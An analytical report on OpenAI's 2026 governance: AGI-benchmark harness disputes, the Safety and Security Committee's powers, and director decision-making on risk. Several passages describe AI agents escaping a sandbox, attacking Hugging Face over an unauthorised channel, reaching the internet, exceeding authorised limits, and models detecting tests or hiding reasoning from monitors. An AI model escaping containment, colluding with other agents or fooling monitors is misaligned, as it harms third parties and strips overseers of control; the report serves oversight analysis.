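The panel might have had its first case in September 2026 if the October terms had still applied. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra and, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, had "declared the AGI era" based on a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

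*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, reports Astra's scores in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model can remember between moves and which tools it can use. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with those features on, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

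OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had understated the abilities of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

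Both sides had a point, because the right harness depends on what a board or panel wants to know. If it wants to compare Astra with another model, it should use the Standard harness for both. Astra's 62.7% on that harness was a huge improvement on Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, and TNW admitted that it had too.

If the panel wants to know what a customer could do with Astra, the Provider Adapter is the better harness, since any developer can use the same features. Human players also remember what they were thinking one move ago, and the charter's definition refers to "systems", which arguably includes the software around a model. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. A panel with a pass mark of 90% would have had to accept Astra in one harness and reject it in the other, even if its members agreed on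 every fact.

Accepting help from a custom harness would also have been awkward for OpenAI, because if clearing ARC-AGI-3 that way were enough for AGI, Anthropic would have had it as well. TNW reported that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

Both of Astra's scores are weak evidence about its ability to do economically valuable work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize also defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra meets even that definition. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on Astra "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", and a director reading quickly could miss the words "on the benchmark". The parity was in the number of moves. In the Provider Adapter harness,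 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

A panel applying the charter would have learned more from tests of paid work, where the evidence was mixed. TNW reported that in trials by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's new model, Astra, did better than its old one on long knowledge-work tasks but apparently did worse, by about as much, on a benchmark weighted by economic value. That benchmark is the test that sounds closest to the charter's wording.

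The panel would also have had to decide which version of the evidence to use. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. One of them, Astra's hallucination rate, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. That is a reasonable explanation for small differences, but a panel could not verify a declaration until someone had finalized the model version, settings and results.

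### Directors or experts

Specialists would have handled questions such as how a harness affects a score better than most directors. In 2023 the outside directors would have had to rely on Sutskever to explain such things, or find their own adviser.

It is less certain that the panel makes the decision more independent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use, and Siegler asked who would be on it. In their announcements, the companies did not specify who would choose and pay the members, or whether the panel would publish its reasons. Many of the people best able to judge frontier models have worked for companies that build them.

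The panel could also only stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early. The published terms gave nobody the power to make the panel examine a system that OpenAI preferred not to declare as AGI. OpenAI might have had good reasons not to declare one, for instance if it still needed Microsoft's goodwill.

A panel also makes it less clear who is accountable for a bad decision. An attorney general can sue the nonprofit's directors, but panel members would probably have owed the two companies only what their contracts required. Casey told VentureBeat that corporate law generally expects directors to oversee issues that are important enough to the company, and the arrival of AGI would surely qualify. The directors still had that duty under the October agreement, since OpenAI had to decide whether to declare AGI at all.

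A panel would have been slower than a board vote, but the delay would hardly have mattered for this contract. If the verdict came three months late, the companies could correct the revenue share afterwards. Delay would be much more serious if safety precautions depended on the verdict, but the published terms provided only for "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models. A panel was therefore a sensible way to settle a commercial dispute between two companies with opposite interests, though it would have been a poor substitute for directors who understood what OpenAI had built.

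The directors may still have to make a harder judgement of the same kind. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter does not specify who should make this capability forecast about someone else's research.

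In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", The Decoder reported later that year. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. Directors cannot judge whether that forecast is realistic, or later whether it came true, unless they get management to define the term in writing first.

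## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they often learned about safety reviews only by asking or by chance. OpenAI has since made a standing group of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), responsible for asking about these reviews. The SSC belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, reviews new models and can stop their release. Its hardest year so far was 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company's servers, a new model reached the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework, and OpenAI interrupted training twice.

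### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI's board formed the SSC in May 2024, led by Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). OpenAI had just dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on the most serious dangers from AI, and both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was also helping to review safety practices he was responsible for as chief executive.

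After a 90-day review, OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent committee of the board. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists the members as D'Angelo, Seligman, Paul Nakasone and the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. Altman was no longer a member. The committee could now delay a release until management had dealt with its concerns, and OpenAI's leaders had to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, as Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported.

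### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's board had granted these powers and could have withdrawn them. Withdrawing them became much harder in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a PBC. It made about twenty commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their not objecting, and several of these were about the SSC.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI places the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit, not the company. The committee's general task is "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices of the Corporation" and the businesses it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

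The committee's strongest power is to order the company to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so the directors can hold back a model if they think the safety framework's tests missed something.

If the committee decides that a new model's filters are too weak, it can tell the company to delay the release until they are fixed, and the contract should oblige the company to comply. If managers released the model anyway, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors, and the attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent.

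The memorandum also lets the committee's chair attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. It entitles him to whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives about the safety and security of AI. But he would not learn through this clause about an incident that managers kept from the company's board.

A separate clause requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So the SSC could probably get its own technical staff, with access to unreleased models, if the nonprofit's board supported the request.

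Delaware obtained similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September 2026 met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline.

The agreements have some gaps. OpenAI must warn California before it makes a material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission for every such change. The committee's explicit power to halt a model concerns its release, while most of the trouble in 2026 came before release, during training and testing. The words "model development" suggest that the committee's approval right extends to those stages, but Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained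 which decisions it counts as "safety and security". If managers treat restarting a test as routine research, the committee might never hear of it.

Not For Private Gain is a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and its authors are not neutral. One of them, Tyler Whitmer, founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal, and the 2026 report reviews each commitment and marks several as kept.

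### How a finding reaches the committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Evaluators first measure what a model can do in each. The Safety Advisory Group, which is part of management, then determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how such determinations reach the advisory group and the SSC.

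By the time a finding reaches the directors, evaluators have chosen what to test and the advisory group has decided what the results mean. The directors can ask for the underlying data, and Kolter has testified that they do. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he told the court in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, as quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the model.

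This is the best available evidence that the committee can judge what it is told. A request for data that delays a release could change the decision, and two of the committee's four members, Kolter and Christiano, are AI researchers. Kolter testified under oath, but he had an interest in showing that his committee works. In the published extract, he did not name the two models or explain what worried the directors. He also testified that nobody had resisted the committee's requests, which may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee had not yet asked management to give up much.

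The committee's ability to check what it is told is more doubtful. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired staff to make grants. When a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". He was right that the Foundation does not need a research laboratory, but four directors without staff have to rely on the company's employees to tell them whether the company's tests were any good.

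OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year" but, as of September 2026, had not updated it since April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework therefore does not reflect the split between nonprofit and company, or the SSC's power under the memorandum to halt a model that the thresholds would allow. An employee who relied on the framework alone would not learn that the committee could still act on a worrying result just below a threshold.

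In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. It covers testing in less detail than the Preparedness Framework and mostly applies to models released to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. Violating the newer framework can lead to penalties under California's AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI therefore has a clearer legal reason to follow it than the Preparedness Framework, and the committee has to oversee the commitments that appear only in the latter.

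### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The first stage of this route may have changed in July 2026. The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to lead this work, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

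In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), who relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and for hacking, and described the change as streamlining before a share sale. Nobody seems to have lost their job.

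OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The quoted statement did not mention Scandinaro. Constantin noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report and admitted that her outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

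The two accounts agree that senior people in different teams now handle different risks. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team, but that matters less to the SSC than who combines the findings. If the hacking specialists and the self-improvement specialists each rate a model just below their threshold, each result looks acceptable by itself, but the model may be more dangerous than either result suggests. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain should notice this, and she would also have a great deal of influence over what the advisory group and the directors hear.

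The arrangement may also help specialists spot problems earlier, because they work alongside the people training the model. On 7 August, about a week after the reported change, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. That finding still reached people with the authority to pause work, whether or not it went to the committee.

### The attack on Hugging Face

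In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published their own investigation. Not For Private Gain, summarising their findings, writes that about 1,200 AI agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

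OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to stop the agents. In May a team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking evaluations three days later. The monitors that scan models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour were not running on these evaluations.

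It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain cites both August investigations but could not establish whether the committee had played a part, so neither seems to settle the question. METR and Redwood's investigation was unlikely to, because it concerned the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI's report was more useful for governance because it acknowledged the missing monitoring, but its disclosures concerned staff decisions. Kolter's testimony cannot help either, because he gave it on 12 May, the day OpenAI's researchers later identified as the start of the agents' use of the message board.

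OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. The committee is the natural body to question management, and if the directors did not hear in June that agents were evading their confinement, it needs to find out who decided not to tell them. But if the directors did hear, someone else should ask why the tests continued, because the committee is badly placed to investigate itself.

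Directors could have made the attack less likely without predicting it. The committee had the authority to demand a list of the evaluations that ran without monitoring, and that list would have exposed the gap. Even a director with no technical training could have asked for it, because the question was about a safety process.

The attack was part of a longer series. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Most of these incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks. The state alleges that in June, models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. Other cases involved American government sites. To have a chance of seeing a pattern in time, directors would have needed to receive such reports as they came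 in, rather than together in the autumn. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the SSC informed.

### Astra, the pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI responded to the August finding about Astra by pausing internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run remained on hold while OpenAI gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

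These steps were costly, and OpenAI deserves credit for them. But it restarted the largest run on 28 August, then designated Astra as Critical and launched it in September. Not For Private Gain interprets the Preparedness Framework as calling for a halt to further development once a model reaches that level. The framework contained no safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level but had not done so. It put together the protections for Astra as it went along, including isolated testing, stronger encryption and more monitoring.

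The protections may have been good, but directors had no written standard to check them against. If management claimed that Astra was safe enough to launch, the SSC could not ask whether the safeguards met the framework's requirements for a Critical model and would have had to decide for itself what was sufficient.

The 2024 rules required managers to brief the committee on a launch of this size. If managers followed those rules, the committee reviewed Astra and chose not to stop it. This is an inference from the procedure, and it does not show what the directors asked, whether they set conditions, or whether they also approved the restart of training.

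On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

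Four part-time directors could not have responded within 18 minutes, and a safety system should not depend on their doing so. They can decide in advance when staff must stop a run, and they can require evidence before it resumes. The decision to restart after 11 days is therefore the best test of the SSC.

At the end of September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. However, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card, which describes a model's risks, for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

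In its November account, OpenAI writes that "we" paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which could mean managers, directors or both. A formal order from the committee would be clear evidence that the board acted, but a decision by management is not evidence that the committee had no influence. Managers who expect the committee to reject a model may withdraw it first, leaving no record of the committee's influence. OpenAI's managers might equally have been worried about regulators and customers after the summer's incidents.

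### Two boards with nearly the same members

All nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board, so they would have a large majority in any Foundation vote on whether to discipline them.

Critics have objected to this since the restructuring. In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence. The boards have since added Vélez and Vince, whose companies are both significant OpenAI customers.

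The best reply is that the SSC's power is legally binding, regardless of who else sits on the boards. Under the California Department of Justice's memorandum, the company's charter requires its directors "to consider only the Mission" when they deal with safety and security, and forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests. D'Angelo and Nakasone, who sit on both boards and on the SSC, so have the same legal goal on these matters in either role. Hearing the company's business plans firsthand may also make them better informed. Kolter also testified about two formal delays, which is the kind of evidence Weissman found lacking.

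This reply correctly describes the committee's powers, but it does not show that the committee will use them. The memorandum protects the SSC's authority more firmly than its membership. It requires the chair to stay off the company's board but leaves the choice of the other members open, so a board dominated by the company's directors could presumably replace a troublesome member without changing the committee's powers. A legal duty to ignore profit also cannot make a director notice a problem that managers have described as minor. Outside lawyers and the company's own compliance chief provide the annual training that directors on both boards must attend on their separate duties.

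The company would find it hard to ignore an order from the committee to halt a model. Outsiders would struggle to challenge a failure to give one, because they usually cannot tell whether the committee weighed a risk and accepted it or never heard about it. On joining the committee, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). The committee itself has so far given outsiders little evidence by which to judge it in this way.

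### OpenAI's changes and California's lawsuit

Most of OpenAI's changes in the autumn strengthen management's control of its models. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It also issued guidelines for safer training, based on containment, monitoring and training models to act as intended. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI regards safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star". A new system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

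OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the records of the July attack. In the replay, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test favored the system because OpenAI knew what the attack looked like when it built the monitoring. Faster alerts will help the SSC only if someone reports the serious ones to it. OpenAI also said in August that it would update the Preparedness Framework, but the safety page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

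A more promising change for the committee came on 16 November, when OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.

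Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of that promise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also needs formal confirmation from OpenAI, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees say. These limits matter more to the public than to the SSC, which could ask to read the unredacted findings and question the assessors without managers present.

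California sued OpenAI on the day of that announcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had served a subpoena at the start of October as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta now blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

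According to IBTimes UK, the state's two claims rest on consumer protection law and public nuisance, not on a breach of the 2025 memorandum. But the defendants include both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could demand the SSC's documents and question its members under oath about what they knew before July.

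## Paul Christiano's forecast and how a divided board decides

Members of OpenAI's SSC seldom tell the public how large they think the risks are, but when Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, he published a probability that people would lose control of AI. Other directors of AI companies have said much less. A board whose members disagree about such a probability still has to decide whether to release a model, and the way it combines their opinions can change the decision.

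### Christiano's numbers

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and worked on testing frontier models for the American government.

In his statement, Christiano wrote that full automation of AI research could take "anywhere from several months to several years". Automated researchers could then improve the models that do the research, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. He expects this to produce superintelligent AI, and thinks that without much better alignment people would permanently lose control of it. In a footnote he put the risk, all things considered, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these were subjective beliefs and that he had no model capable of precise estimates.

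The two figures imply that he expected the danger to grow after the first year. A 4% risk in the first year leaves a 96% chance of getting through it, and a 15% risk over three years leaves an 85% chance of getting through all three. After a safe first year, the chance of getting through the next two is therefore 0.85 / 0.96, or about 88.5%. If those two years are equally dangerous, each carries a risk of about 5.9%, since the square root of 0.885 is about 0.941.

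Christiano sounded more alarmed in November. In the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto, he described a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. According to the text published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he also said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down.

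It's unclear how far his estimate had moved. In terms of ratios, 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%. It probably rose, because he cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that in his second lecture he asked what would happen if machine learning saw a similar surge, though he conceded that the field is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power.

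Press coverage made the numbers harder to compare. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) opened by applying the 50% estimate to "the next year or so", although Christiano had given it for the fastest possible development, not for a single year. Wilkins also quoted Christiano's estimate of "maybe 20 percent" for a wider event, in which AI disrupts normal life within a year by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage. A director who had read only the headlines could have seen 4%, 10%, 20% and 50% given for what looked like the same risk.

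Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board and the SSC but not on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations" in his remaining job as an adviser to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The recusal does not stop him from judging OpenAI's models for the Foundation.

He gave the lectures and the interview as a private citizen, so his numbers are not the board's. He told Patel that "our risk assessment and governance" were probably not mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong. He seems to have meant the whole industry, but the remark is still striking from a member of the SSC.

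### What other directors have said

Christiano wrote that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. OpenAI's own forecast is weaker. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days before his statement, reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that would work "under human supervision". Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A director who treats the two forecasts as the same will think OpenAI expects research to run without people sooner than its own forecast supports.

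Altman had announced the target in a livestream on 28 October 2025, along with a goal of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI says it reached the intern goal on time "according to our measurements". This is some evidence that OpenAI forecasts well, but it is only one success, and OpenAI assessed it itself.

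In an interview published on 12 September 2026, *Fortune* asked Altman about a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, and he declined to give a number of his own. TimesLIVE's *OpenAI’s Altman calls AI extinction risk ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reported that he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, and that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies and governments had to act to avoid taking that risk. He also said that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not do so, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

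Altman and Christiano sit on the same board, but their statements are hard to reconcile. Christiano's estimate of 15% over three years is higher than every number Altman called unacceptable. The comparison is inexact because Altman was asked about extinction, while Christiano's figure covers all developers and is for loss of control, after which he thinks most people "could die". But if the Foundation's directors adopted both Christiano's estimate and Altman's standard, it would be hard for them to let OpenAI continue as before.

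Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He also appears to have signed a joint statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced. The statement warned that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might be faster than people's ability to control the results.

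Kolter, the SSC's chair, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Christiano joined. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety, according to InternetUA's account of the TechCrunch report. He has apparently not publicly given a probability of catastrophe or a date for automated research. The same seems true of Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez and Vince at OpenAI, and of all Anthropic's directors except Amodei. They may have told their colleagues, but outsiders can't tell whether Christiano's views are unusual on his own board.

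### Five directors and one release

An invented example shows why it matters how a board combines its directors' opinions. Five directors must decide whether to release a model that might cause $100 billion of harm. They put the chance of that harm at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. Delaying the release would cost $2 billion and halve the risk.

If the chance of harm is *p*, the delay prevents an expected loss of half of *p* times $100 billion, or *p* times $50 billion. This exceeds the $2 billion cost when *p* is above 4%. Each director can therefore work out her own vote, but the board's decision depends on how it combines the estimates:

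| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.7% | Delay |
| Median | 2% | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | Release |
| Majority vote | 3 to 2 | Release |

The mean treats each director as equally likely to be right. The most worried director contributes 4 of its 5.7 percentage points, so she could swing the decision by exaggerating. The median guards against this, but it would stay at 2% even if she said 90% and had excellent reasons.

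To find the geometric mean of odds, the board converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. Because the method multiplies odds, a very low estimate can offset a very high one.

If the directors cannot tell whose estimate is right, the strongest case is for using the mean, because it gives the expected harm. The board should agree on a method before hearing the estimates, because a chair who chooses it afterward is in effect choosing the outcome.

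The directors may also disagree about the size of the harm, which can matter more than the forecast. If the harm were $1 trillion, a delay would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.4%, and all five directors would vote for it. Nobody can sensibly put a dollar figure on the permanent loss of control that Christiano fears. The $2 billion cost of a delay is also debatable at OpenAI, where directors are allowed to consider only the mission when they decide on safety. They could presumably count the benefits the public would lose through a delay, but not the lost profit.

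### A test agreed in advance

Now suppose the five directors have a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, meaning those that would cause the harm, and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the director who starts at 2% expects 20 to be dangerous and 980 to be safe. The test would flag 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, 114 in all, so a positive result raises her estimate to 16 / 114, or 14%. It would clear the other 886, including 4 dangerous ones, so a negative result lowers her estimate to 4 / 886, or about 0.5%.

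The same calculation for all five gives:

| Starting estimate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9%, release | 0.1%, release |
| 1% | 7.5%, delay | 0.2%, release |
| 2% | 14%, delay | 0.5%, release |
| 5% | 30%, delay | 1.2%, release |
| 20% | 67%, delay | 5.3%, delay |

Four of the five favour delay after a positive result, and four favour release after a negative one. Their risk estimates still differ, by a factor of 17 after a positive result, but they can agree before the test on how to respond to each result.

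Even the two directors who would dissent have little reason to oppose the rule. The most optimistic director expects it to cost about $7 million more than releasing the model without a test. The most worried director expects it to cost about $480 million more than delaying the release for certain. But without the rule the majority would release the model, and she expects the rule to save about $7.5 billion compared with that.

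OpenAI acted on a trigger of this kind in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Nobody first had to agree on when AI would automate research. According to OpenAI, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week. But their increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. That shift was harmless if the aim was to protect Astra, but a board that wanted to slow research would have to write a trigger that covered the other models too.

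A trigger cannot replace forecasts when the response takes a long time to prepare. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and that this work could take six to 12 months. If developers waited until a test found a model worth stealing, they would start too late. The directors could set the trigger earlier, but they would need a forecast to know how much earlier. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year to build, work must start when the ability reaches an eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles once a year, work can wait until it reaches half that level.

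### Whether directors can trust the error rates

The five directors' agreement depends on the test's error rates, which usually come from management. Suppose management reports that the test catches 80% of dangerous models, but it really catches 20%, because most of them detect the test and behave well during it. A positive result should then only double the odds of danger. The director who began at 2% would reach 3.9%, just below the level at which a delay is justified. A negative result would leave the director who began at 5% at about 4.5%. If the directors used the true error rates, they would vote three to two for release whatever the result, as they did without a test.

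Management may not know the true rates either, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous. Researchers can train models to misbehave and count how many the test catches, but if it catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Models trained to misbehave may also be easier to catch than models that go wrong by accident.

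Error rates can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company's ability to rely on these monitors was "progressively diminishing". The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, but it had tried to keep such supervision away from the chain of thought so that models would have no incentive to hide things there. A director should therefore ask which model the testers used to measure an error rate, and when.

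The SSC has received at least one warning about this from outside management. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, wrote an open letter to the board, the SSC and two other bodies, asking OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They said they had raised concerns internally about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

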